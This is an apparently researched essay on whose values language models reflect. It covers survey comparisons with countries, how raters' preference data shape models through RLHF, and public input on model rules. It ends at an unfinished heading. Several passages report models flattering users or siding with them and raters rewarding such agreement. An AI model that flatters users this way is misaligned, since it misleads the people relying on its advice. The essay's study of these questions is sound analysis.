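Researchers who study language models repeat a familiar mistake from psychology when they report that a model responds like "humans". OpenAI, for example, claimed in its technical report on GPT-4 that the model reached human-level performance on some professional and academic tests, and another team wrote that GPT-3, an older model, scored much like human samples in personality and values. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue and colleagues, including Joseph Henrich, collected such statements and objected that they were made without any caution about which people the comparison covered.

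Researchers now commonly give a model a questionnaire that people in many countries have already answered, and see whose answers it matches most closely. Since values vary between countries, any model will match some countries better than others. It would be a mistake to call its answers human values without checking whose values they reflect.

### How the tests work

Most of these studies use the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, in which interviewers questioned adults in more than 60 countries between 2017 and 2022, usually at home. They asked, for example, whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing, how important religion was in people's lives, and whether children suffer when their mother works for pay.

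Suppose a researcher asks a model the question about working mothers 1,000 times, with options from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree). The model answers 3 800 times and 4 200 times, for an average of 3.2. Respondents average 2.9 in country A and 2.1 in country B. Dividing the differences by 3, the largest possible, puts the model 0.10 from country A and 0.37 from country B. On a second question, the distances are 0.20 and 0.10. One common way to combine the two questions is to square the distances, add them and take the square root, which gives 0.22 for A and 0.38 for B. The model is closer to A overall, although it is closer to B on the second question. Real studies do this with dozens or hundreds of questions.

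A model's answers can match a population's average without matching any one person's. For example, if half of a population answers 1 on a ten-point question and the other half answers 10, a model that always answers 5 or 6 is close to the average. Some researchers therefore compare the percentages who chose each option, or compare the model's answers with one person's at a time. Others name a country in the prompt and check whether the model's answers move closer to those of people in that country. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) applies this test to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, with 101 questions and 13 countries.

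### The 2023 comparison

Atari and his co-authors tested an OpenAI model they call GPT. They collected 1,000 answers to each question and compared the model's answers on 262 items with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The model's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group including Canada, Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. They were furthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. In some respects the model's answers were unlike those of any country, so even the countries closest to it may not have been very similar.

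For their main result, they first correlated the model's answers with each country's average answers across all the questions. They then compared this measure of similarity with the country's cultural distance from the United States, for the 49 nations with available data. The correlation was −0.70, so the more a population differed from Americans, the less the model resembled it.

That correlation largely restates the finding that the model is close to the United States, because researchers calculate cultural distance from earlier waves of the same survey. If a model answers much as Americans do, countries whose answers differ from Americans' will also differ from the model. Similarity to the model also correlated with three measures that do not have this problem: the United Nations' index of human development (0.85), national income per head (0.85) and internet use (0.69).

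But rich countries also tend to have more schooling, more internet users and more text online, and a correlation across national averages cannot separate these factors. It also doesn't show how large the differences are, since −0.70 could describe a steep fall in similarity or a very slight one. Nor can it be applied to individuals, since a well-educated Kenyan may agree with the model more than an American farmer does.

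Atari and colleagues added two psychological tasks. In one, they asked the model which two of three things belong together, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard". The model tended to choose pairs from the same category (hair and beard) over pairs that people use together (hair and shampoo), and its answers were closest to those of participants from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. The human participants came from 31 populations, but in all except one they were visitors to a website, so those samples may not be representative.

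In the other task, people had completed sentences beginning "I am" about themselves. Westerners tend to mention personal traits, and people in many other places mention family and social roles more often. Atari and colleagues asked the model how an "average person" might complete the sentences, and it mostly gave personal traits. Its answers are not quite comparable with people's descriptions of themselves, but they suggest that the model's typical person was Western.

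### Less Western models and human rights

In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) gave the same survey to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, Qwen (a Chinese model) and BLOOM, which was trained on text in 46 languages. Newer models have long since replaced all five. The researchers ranked countries by their similarity to each model and by each WEIRD trait, then compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

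They also checked whether the models' answers conflicted with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or with three regional charters. The table gives the results for democracy and for being Western, followed by the share of answers that conflicted with each document.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-3 | BLOOM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with democracy | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
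| Correlation with being Western | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Universal Declaration | 13.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 15.6% | 14.0% |
| South-East Asian declaration | 16.7% | 13.5% | 15.8% | 14.2% | 13.7% |
| Arab charter | 13.0% | 10.8% | 16.4% | 12.3% | 15.4% |
| African charter | 15.3% | 13.1% | 16.2% | 15.2% | 15.6% |

All five models matched democratic countries better than undemocratic ones. The link with national income was weak, at 0.15 to 0.18. A link as strong as the one Atari and colleagues found with income would normally give about 0.65 on this measure, so the two studies' findings on income conflict. The studies used different models and different measures of similarity, and either difference could explain the conflict.

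Zhou and colleagues report that less WEIRD models, such as BLOOM and Qwen, were "2% to 4% more likely" to produce answers that violate human rights. This matches their table only if it means percentage points above GPT-4, a gap of 2.1 for Qwen and 3.7 for BLOOM. GPT-3.5, which they rate the most WEIRD model, had a violation rate of 13.9%, almost the same as Qwen's 14.0%. BLOOM, the least WEIRD, did slightly better than GPT-3.5 on all three regional charters. GPT-4 had the fewest violations, but the figures don't show that violations rise steadily as models become less Western.

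The scoring is also too rough for such small differences. Three models (GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM) judged all the answers, including their own, and the majority decided. When the researchers checked 150 answers by hand, the judges were right on 91% of them. But if about 14% of answers are violations, a judge that never reported one would be right 86% of the time. Some of the reported violations also don't endorse anything. When GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that opposition candidates are prevented from running "fairly often", the judges counted this as a violation of political rights, though it only describes what happens in elections.

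### Countries and social groups in Europe

Studies that use only national averages cannot show whether a model favours a country or a kind of person who is more common there. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared models with 50,116 individuals from 29 European countries and Israel on 47 questions from the European Social Survey of 2023–24. Models' training text may include the questions and published results of the World Values Survey, and using a newer, less familiar survey reduces that risk.

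The August 2026 study tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, three Claude models up to Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and V4, Mistral Large, and Mistral Medium 3.5 at two settings. By October, newer versions had replaced the OpenAI and Anthropic models.

For each question, a person's agreement with a model is

agreement = 1 − (distance between the two answers ÷ number of options)

If a person answers 3 and the model answers 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, which has 11 options, agreement is 1 − 4/11, or 0.64. The researchers averaged this over the questions that every model had answered. Agreement with the whole population ranged from 0.58 to 0.75 across models.

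Better-off, better-educated and less religious people agreed more with the models. On average across the models, agreement was 0.04 higher among people living most comfortably on their household income than among those struggling most. It was 0.05 higher among Protestants than among Muslims, the group with the lowest agreement. The largest gap was 0.09, between Sweden and Bulgaria, which is an average difference of about one point on a question with 11 options.

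Differences between countries in agreement with the models hardly shrank when Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of social groups. They did this to test whether Swedes, for example, agree more with the models simply because more of them are rich, educated or secular. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation between countries fell only from 0.032 to 0.029. Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in individual agreement, depending on the model, which was at least about as much as 15 social traits explained together. Country and the traits together explained between 28% and 43%.

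When the researchers used only 21 questions about abstract personal values, country explained much less for most of the models, and less than the social traits did. The full set also includes practical and political matters such as immigration, the European Union and gay rights, where national debates may matter more. So whether a model is biased towards countries or towards classes depends on what a researcher means by values.

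This way of scoring also rewards models that avoid taking a position. Suppose a population's answers are spread evenly from 0 to 10. A model that always answers 5 gets an average agreement of 0.75, and one that always answers 10 gets 0.55, although each matches the answer of one person in 11. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which had the two highest scores, often chose the middle of the scale. Wightman and colleagues checked the effect of extreme answers on their results and concluded that it might explain part, but not all, of the main differences between groups.

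### Advice about family and work

People ask chatbots for advice more often than they ask them to fill in surveys. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) wrote ten dilemmas on topics such as arranged marriage, ageing parents and a manager's bad decision. He sent them to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, writing as people from ten countries, in English and in local languages. All three models have since been superseded. Two other models rated the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

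Overall, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than people in the same countries. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points, but advice to Japanese users was less individualist than Japanese survey answers.

These gaps are unreliable because the survey questions behind them seem to be the wrong ones. The study compares advice about a wife's career with question 75, which it describes as being about gender roles, and advice about marriage with question 45, which it describes as being about divorce. In the World Values Survey, question 75 is about confidence in universities and question 45 is about respect for authority. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), a catalogue entry for the American data, gives the same wording for question 45. The wrong labels could be harmless if the data were right, but the values look wrong for divorce because they would make Germans and Americans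 much less accepting of it than South Koreans.

The scale causes a further problem. Several countries have a survey score of exactly 1 or 5. Jeripity Venkata explains these scores as national averages at the end of the scale, but that would require everyone in the country to give the same extreme answer. More likely, the calculation set the lowest country at 1 and the highest at 5. Japan scores 5 on four of the ten dilemmas, so no advice on those four could have scored as more individualist than Japan.

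The ratings of the advice do not depend on the survey. On a scale where 3 means balanced, the ratings ranged from 3.05 for India to 4.40 for Germany when the user wrote in English and named a country. The models therefore adapted to the country, but their advice leaned towards the individual nearly everywhere. This lean may instead reflect a tendency to side with the user, who already wants the individualist option in most of the dilemmas ("I do not want to give up my career"). The rating models were also told which country the user came from, which may have influenced their ratings.

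Writing the prompt in the local language made little difference once the user had named a country. Claude's rating fell by 0.14, Gemini's rose by 0.14, and the change for GPT-5.4 was too small to be sure of. Translation alone is evidently not a reliable way to get advice that reflects local values.

### Answers that change with the format

Researchers who survey people assume that respondents hold opinions before they are asked. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) doubt that this is true of language models. They tested versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large that have since been replaced.

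One experiment put 180 survey questions to the models in formats that differed only trivially. Some reversed the order of the options, and others asked for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human answers. A model would shift by that much if it moved one step in the same direction on about a third of the four-option questions.

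They also tested preferences that the models did not state directly. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in opposing cultural styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models then rated them. Some apparent values were far more stable than others. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before giving a rating had a large effect on its preference between long-term and short-term outlooks (0.77), but almost none on its attitude to hierarchy (0.02).

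The team then told the models to answer as people from particular countries would. On average, the gap between the models' answers and the human answers was about six times the gap between different countries' answers. It was still about twice the gap between countries when the researchers used prompts they had optimized with real survey answers.

This comparison is somewhat harsh, and many individual citizens would fail it too, because a single answer can be further from a country's average than national averages are from each other. If a country's average is 0.5 on a four-option question scored from 0 to 1, the nearest options are at 0.33 and 0.67. A model that gives one answer must then miss by at least 0.17, which is more than the typical difference between countries.

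Mazeika and colleagues gave GPT-4o a forced choice between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries. The model again favoured some countries when it was forced to choose, but it chose "no preference" every time when that option was available.

The same dispute arose over the Moral Machine, when Bigman and Gray gave players the option of treating everyone equally. If a model gives a neutral answer when allowed to, its forced choices can't be described as its considered view of what lives are worth. Those choices may still be meaningful, since random choices would not consistently favour the same countries, and a model may have to choose in some real uses.

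People's answers also change with the wording and the number of options, and Khan and colleagues chose several of their variations because they are known to affect people. Survey researchers deal with this by using the same wording for everyone. That works less well for comparing people with models, because reversing the options may change a model's answers much more than a person's. This is a problem of measurement invariance. Wightman and colleagues cite research suggesting that even among people, the World Values Survey does not measure values in the same way outside the richest democracies.

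A better defence is that the same tilt towards rich Western populations appears in two different surveys and in models from several companies. Format effects that push answers in random directions would not readily produce this, because they should partly cancel out over many questions. Wightman and colleagues also cite earlier work that found models fairly consistent on questions about values. They did not vary the wording themselves, but they asked each question 20 times. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer every time to 77% of the questions, compared with 15% for DeepSeek V4.

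The evidence therefore supports the broad tilt fairly well, but not the exact distance between one model and one country. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their plans in advance, as many psychologists now do, and look for conditions under which their own results fail. They do not claim that the tests are invalid in principle.

Even stable survey answers may not predict behaviour. In Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas, the models encouraged people to follow their own wishes about marriage, but usually advised caution to an employee who wanted to challenge a manager. A single score for individualism would not have predicted both responses.

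### Whether a model should match a country's average

Calling these differences bias implies that a model ought to answer as a country's people do, but on some questions few people would want that. The World Values Survey asks whether it is ever justifiable for a man to beat his wife. In New Zealand, 91% of respondents said "never", compared with 23% in Tajikistan. GPT-3.5 answered "never". Matching the Tajik average would have required it to say that beating is sometimes acceptable, favoring the majority over the women affected and the 23% who agreed with them.

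Zhou and colleagues conclude that WEIRD answers are not always harmful. They suggest writing human rights principles into a model's training, though they expect this to solve only part of the problem. Their argument is persuasive for their example, domestic violence, but human rights leave many survey questions unsettled. Neither staying at home to care for ageing parents nor moving abroad violates anyone's rights. If models consistently favour one of these choices, users in places that favour the other can reasonably complain, even though neither answer is wrong.

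Models can also describe a population's views accurately without endorsing them, as when a user wants to know how people in Egypt would react to an advertisement or a proposed law. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) suggests that models did this badly. They portrayed different countries as similar, placing them near the middle of almost every scale and far from the real survey results. A country whose actual answers fall near the middle would therefore look well represented, even though the model had captured nothing particular about it. These errors are factual, so they matter regardless of which values a model ought to express.

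### Evidence about causes

Atari and colleagues think the training text is the most likely cause. People in the poorest countries are the least likely to have internet access, and English dominates the text that developers collect. Of the five models Zhou and colleagues tested, BLOOM had the most multilingual training and was the least WEIRD, which is consistent with this explanation. But BLOOM also differs from the others in its developers, design and later training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the text.

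The European results only partly fit the idea that models reflect the people who write online. If so, the heaviest internet users should give the answers closest to the models'. Their answers were closer than average, but so were those of the people who spend the least time online. Living in a rich Western country may matter more than writing online, or the two groups may give similar answers to the models for different reasons.

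Jeripity Venkata suggests two further causes. Raters from individualist societies may prefer advice that stresses personal choice, and developers' written principles may encourage such advice. He notes that Anthropic trains Claude on principles that include individual autonomy. But in his results, GPT-5.4 gave almost equally individualist advice without being trained on Anthropic's principles. This is evidence against those principles being the main cause, although OpenAI may use similar ones.

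All these studies compare finished models that differ in training text, raters and instructions at once, so they provide evidence of a tilt, but their explanations for it remain conjecture. A developer could test the explanations by training copies of one model on the same text with raters from different countries and giving every copy the same survey.

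## Who supplies the preference data that train language models

Models' survey answers tilt towards rich Western countries, perhaps partly because of the raters whose choices shape a model late in its training. A developer first trains a model to predict text, after which the model can continue any document but is not yet an assistant. The developer then adjusts it with the raters' preference data, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model scores answers as the raters would.

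The usual formula for turning scores into predicted choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If responses A and B have equal scores, the chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. A one-point lead for A raises it to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. Training uses raters' choices to estimate the scores. If many raters compare the same pair, A's lead settles at the natural logarithm of the ratio of raters who prefer A to those who prefer B.

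Suppose a woman asks whether to take a job abroad. Answer A encourages her to go, and answer B encourages her to stay near her ageing parents. In one group of people, 70% prefer A, and in another 20% do. If 90% of the raters come from the first group, the pooled share who prefer A is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 65%. On a log-odds scale, A scores ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62, higher than B. A language model trained hard enough on these scores will give everyone A, including the second group, where 80% prefer B.

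With equal numbers of raters from each group, the share who prefer A falls to 45%, the reward difference between A and B becomes about −0.20, and everyone gets B. The switch from A to B happens when the second group supplies 40% of the raters. No rater's preference has changed, and the reward model is right about the raters it learned from. It is parochial to treat those raters' pooled choice as what people in general prefer.

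The scores also leave out a lot about the individual rater. Someone who slightly prefers answer A and someone who finds answer B offensive both choose A, and neither gives a reason. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) point to InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model whose raters had to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, but whose training reduced all three to a single score.

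### What is known about the raters

In 2022, Anthropic gathered one of the best-known early collections of preference data to train a helpful and harmless assistant. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares it with two later collections designed to cover a wider range of people.

| | Anthropic, 2022 | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
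| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Average per rater | 1,473 | 18 | 65 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Raters in samples balanced by age, sex and ethnicity | None | 473, in two countries | 2,215, in five countries |

The Anthropic data came from only 115 raters, so each person's taste strongly influenced it. Only one rater judged each prompt, so the data cannot be used to measure how often two people would have disagreed about the same answers.

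Outsiders know less about the raters behind current commercial models. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale write that preference data have often come from crowdworkers, technology workers and students in WEIRD populations, and that there is little transparency about the process. Arnett could count psychology's participants because most journal articles said where they lived. A similar count of raters would depend on what companies choose to publish.

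### What PRISM participants preferred

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each participant's opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers asked for some conversations about personal values and some about controversial subjects, where they expected the most disagreement. They linked all 8,011 conversations to the participants' profiles.

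The sample is broader than most but shares some limits with Many Labs 2. Participants were all English-speaking workers on the same recruitment website, and were disproportionately white, Western and educated. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale count only one African and two South American countries in the sample, presumably by where participants lived.

The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. Mistral-7b rose seven places among participants in Africa, and Llama-7b fell seven places among those in Asia. These shifts are weak evidence about the preferences of whole continents, because random groups of 100 participants also produced very different rankings. The rankings also varied by subject. Zephyr-7b did well in controversial conversations but not in ordinary ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

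Kirk and colleagues simulated what happens when a small group chooses one model for everybody. In the American sample, a model chosen by 100 men suited the population less well than one chosen by 100 representative people. A model chosen by 100 white participants seemed to suit the population slightly better on average, but it suited non-white participants worse, which average satisfaction alone would not show.

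No model was the first choice of a majority of Americans. The most popular one had a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice out of four, well above the 25% expected from guessing.

Before the conversations, participants also wrote a few sentences about how an AI model should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted these into values. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. People meant different things by truth. Some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted every side of an argument, and others wanted facts that political correctness might suppress. A model that always followed expert consensus would satisfy the first group but might look biased to the last.

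Other requests conflicted. Of the 229 people who mentioned whether a model should seem human, 131 wanted it to, 76 did not, and 22 had mixed feelings. People also disagreed about safety restrictions, which some saw as protection and others as censorship.

These counts are approximate. Two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Participants also wrote what came to mind first, so someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted.

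### Differences between countries and between individuals

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, ran a much larger survey. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts in a local language, such as requests for travel advice or help with writing. For each prompt, they chose among four answers: two that expressed opposite values, one that was balanced, and a Llama model's standard answer.

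Most of the prompts tested one of two contrasts that researchers had drawn from the World Values Survey: secular and rational values against traditional and religious ones, or self-expression against survival, meaning economic and physical security. In all five countries, scores clustered around the balanced answer, but substantial numbers of people leaned towards each combination of values.

Some of that spread is probably noise. Each person's score on a contrast was based on about seven choices, if the prompts were evenly divided. Someone who picked among the three written answers at random would often score far from the middle. The survey therefore exaggerates how much individuals differ, though noise is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement.

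The differences that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale highlight in the PRISM answers allow another rough comparison. Those between regions ranged from 8 to 21 percentage points, and those by sex or education ranged from 4 to 26. People in Latin America, for example, were 13 points less likely than the comparison group to ask for truthfulness, and men were about 13 points less likely than others to ask for a friendly and caring model. The 26-point difference was in support for safety restrictions, which was lower among men who mentioned them, but it was not statistically significant when the researchers left out mixed answers. The researchers had no prior hypotheses and searched many possible differences, so the largest gaps may shrink in new data.

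Both studies suggest that people within a country disagree at least as much as countries do, as values surveys also find. A large, representative sample from one country could therefore contain most of the preferences found in the others, but in different proportions, and those proportions affect what a reward model learns. In the example of the job abroad, even if the same two groups existed in every country, the model's advice would still depend on where the developer hired raters.

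### Answers that raters never see

Recruiting different raters does not help if they all choose from the same narrow set of answers. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model generates only secular replies for raters to compare, those who prefer a religious reply can't express that preference. For a similar reason, an American questionnaire failed to capture the Iranian concept of *qeirat*.

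To see how common this is, the team gave the survey's prompts to 21 models. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of the human scores matched or exceeded the lowest model scores on both scales. The models' lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

Developers usually get candidate answers by running a model several times on the same prompt. On average, a set of four such answers included a traditional one only 15% of the time and one that stressed survival 30% of the time. When the researchers asked a model for four answers representing diverse values, these figures rose to 60% and 53%.

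They then tested whether models could learn the missing preferences through training. A judge based on GPT-4o chose the answers that best matched a given value, and the researchers trained Llama models on its choices. With the original PRISM answers, the trained models expressed the value more than the untrained ones did in about as many cases as chance would predict. With the more varied answers, they did so roughly 70% to 90% of the time. Because the same judge labelled the data and scored the results, the experiment shows that the models could learn these values, but not that people who hold them would like the models better.

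The team used this technique to build Community Alignment, with raters from the same five countries as in the survey. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure disagreement directly. Raters earned between $28 and $90 an hour, which makes collecting such data expensive. Meta published the data for other developers and researchers.

### Public input on written rules

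Developers can also ask the public for general rules. In a method called Constitutional AI, a developer writes a list of principles, and an AI model judges which answers follow them best. Although someone still has to write the principles, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that this method is more transparent than relying on crowdworkers' choices, because anyone can read and debate the principles.

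For *Collective Constitutional AI*, a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for an AI model and vote on one another's proposals. The sample was representative by age, income, sex and region, except that it excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. Moderation reduced 1,127 statements to 275.

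The researchers sorted participants into two groups by their voting patterns. They then multiplied the share of each group that agreed with a statement:

consensus = share agreeing in group 1 × share agreeing in group 2

A statement supported by 90% of one group and 50% of the other scores 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, while one supported by 70% of both scores 0.49. The method therefore favours agreement across groups, whatever their sizes. For the job abroad, A scores 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.14, and B scores 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24. B would still score higher if the group that favours it supplied only a tenth of the participants.

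*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the shares partly answers this objection, but it does not protect a minority too small to form its own voting group.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own, keeping everything else the same. The two sets of principles shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The models performed almost equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the model trained on the public's principles scored lower for social bias in all nine categories tested.

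The public model was nevertheless slightly less likely to match the political opinions of Americans, from the most liberal to the most conservative. The researchers think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often. People who are not impartial may still want a model to be, so a survey that measures how closely a model's opinions match a country's can fail to show whether the model behaves as people there want.

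OpenAI has sought opinions from more countries. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reports that pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some changes to the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a further OpenAI study of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All of them could read English. Each person saw between five and 20 prompts and ranked four answers to each, and an AI model ranked the same answers according to the Spec.

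People agreed with the AI model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already trained on human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec.

OpenAI adopted some of the changes the responses suggested, postponed others and rejected others. It did not check with participants that the final proposals reflected what they meant. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company uses the Model Spec as a shared framework for training, so the public's answers could affect its products. But the reported changes are to the written rules, and neither OpenAI's study nor Anthropic's measured a change in a released model's behaviour resulting from public input.

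### More people, or different models

The most direct response is to ask more people and sample them better. In the PRISM simulations, larger and more representative groups usually chose models that suited the population better. Fairness is another reason to sample more broadly. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who holds that people may accept principles they disagree with if the process for choosing them was fair.

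Even a perfectly representative sample can leave a minority with answers it didn't prefer. If 65% of the world preferred A, the sample would show that, and the other 35% would get A too. Supporters of wider samples can reply that developers don't have to go by majority vote. The consensus score in the Anthropic study is one alternative, and data from many people on the same prompt allow others, but no rule can protect a group whose preferences nobody has recorded.

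Other researchers would let models differ by user or community. In the example of the job abroad, giving everyone A satisfies 65% of people if the population has the same mix as the raters. Giving A to the first group and B to the second satisfies 71% (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.8). The gain is small because people within each group also disagree. A model fitted to each person could do better still, and there is little reason to impose one answer on questions such as how human a chatbot should sound.

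Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that this approach is dangerous as a general rule because some widely held values are harmful. They cite estimates that about 30% of adults worldwide think children need physical punishment. In Iraq and Lebanon, fewer than half of respondents to the World Values Survey said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. A model that followed local opinion could help people pay bribes and make corruption harder to escape.

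They also report that about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt say that getting a job through personal connections is common. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it describes how people get jobs, and many respondents may resent the practice. Supporters of varied models also accept limits. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that leading proposals already exclude hateful or unreasonable answers. The remaining dispute is over where the limits should be and who should set them.

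### Principles in place of preferences

Kazeev and Phan want developers to set those limits first. They propose training models to be competent, meaning that their advice solves the user's problem, while staying accurate, honest and lawful. Developers could not trade accuracy, honesty or lawfulness for user approval. A model might write a persuasive sales pitch, for example, but it should not invent a customer's testimonial. Local preferences would still decide matters such as tone and real trade-offs such as economic growth against conservation.

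One argument is that people reward answers they would reject on reflection. Users say they want the truth, but raters tend to favour answers that agree with them. When raters lack expertise, they may mistake length, fluency and confidence for quality. Recruiting raters with these habits from more countries would not correct the problem.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 responses that made factual claims. Nine of those responses contained at least one error, and in two cases the user had chosen the answer with the most mistakes. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, but they do show that a user's preference for an answer does not guarantee that it is true.

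Critics could say that accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness are themselves Western ideals. Kazeev and Phan admit that any defence of these ideals comes from some tradition, but reply that each can be checked against something other than popular opinion. For instance, people can check a claim against the facts and judge advice by whether it worked.

This reply is strongest for accuracy, because a vaccine's effects don't depend on what people in a country believe about them. It is weaker for competence, because someone must decide which results count. Kazeev and Phan give the example of educational advice, which a researcher could judge by a student's later earnings, independence or contribution to society. They base the choice of measure on the user's goals, so the judgment again depends on preferences.

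Lawfulness is harder still. By their account, physical punishment of children at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, and 67 countries criminalize consensual same-sex relations. They say the rule of law means predictable and impartial rules, and doesn't require a model to support every statute. But a country could apply an unjust law predictably and impartially, so their four requirements don't clearly exclude some of the values they object to most. A list of human rights would exclude more of them, but it would rely openly on a moral position.

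Another argument for public input over expert principles is that a small group of developers has no obvious authority to choose values for everyone else. Kazeev and Phan respond that majorities have often supported discrimination, and that written requirements are easier to challenge than the hidden effects of raters' choices. They want developers to publish each version of these requirements and let affected communities contest it.

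Even if developers adopted all four requirements, they would still need to know what people prefer. Accuracy and honesty do not settle whether the woman should take the job abroad or stay near her parents. Kazeev and Phan treat choices between individual and collective values as legitimate disagreements and think a model should adapt to them. A developer who followed their proposal would still have to decide whom to ask.

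## Claims about model behaviour drawn from few models, languages and research centres

Psychology's warning about narrow samples applies directly to surveys and to comparisons of model answers, because people supply the data in both. Alignment researchers also make claims about the models themselves, for example that language models flatter their users, and they can sample models too narrowly as well. A finding about one company's models in English may not hold for another company's models, or for the same models in another language, on another task or with other users.

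### A warning from animal research

Biologists have adapted the warning about WEIRD samples to nonhuman subjects. In *How STRANGE are your study animals?*, Webster and Rutz (2020) ask researchers to compare the animals they test with the wider population they want to draw conclusions about. STRANGE stands for the ways the tested animals may be unusual: social background; trappability and self-selection; rearing history; acclimation and habituation; natural changes in responsiveness; genetic make-up; and experience.

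In one experiment, sunfish that had swum into funnel traps began eating in the laboratory sooner than sunfish caught in nets. A biologist who used only the traps would have overestimated how quickly the species settles into captivity.

WEIRD describes one group of people, while STRANGE lists influences that can affect any animal. That makes STRANGE easier to apply to AI, because researchers don't have to decide which models count as Western. Webster and Rutz do not discuss AI, but some of their categories have rough counterparts in AI models. A model's family resembles an animal's genetic make-up, and its training resembles an animal's rearing history.

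Trappability perhaps has the closest counterpart, because researchers tend to study the models that are easiest to use. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, planned to test the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 but replaced it with K2.5. Each response from K2.6 took 288 seconds and cost $0.14, compared with 80 seconds and $0.004 for K2.5. Other researchers choose small open-weight models, which anyone can download, because they need probabilities that companies do not fully release for their leading models.

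Webster and Rutz suspected that sampling biases were widespread in animal research, but said that biologists still needed to measure them. In *It's not just the animals that are STRANGE*, Farrar and Ostojić agree that such biases are probably a major reason why findings fail to replicate or generalize, though they call for a more comprehensive and cautious approach.

### Research mostly in English

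Language is the best-documented limit on research into model safety. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found a large and growing gap between research on English and research on other languages. Even widely used non-English languages received minimal attention, and researchers rarely studied one of them on its own. It also found that researchers studying English poorly documented which language they had studied, much as psychologists often failed to say whom they had sampled. The review covers conferences on language processing, so it misses alignment research published elsewhere.

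Safety tests are also concentrated in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets (78%) were entirely in English.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) objects that earlier reviews put African languages into a general "low-resource" category of languages with little training text. Henrich's warning about penguins applies here too, since Swahili and Telugu may have nothing in common except a shortage of text.

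### The joint tests by government institutes

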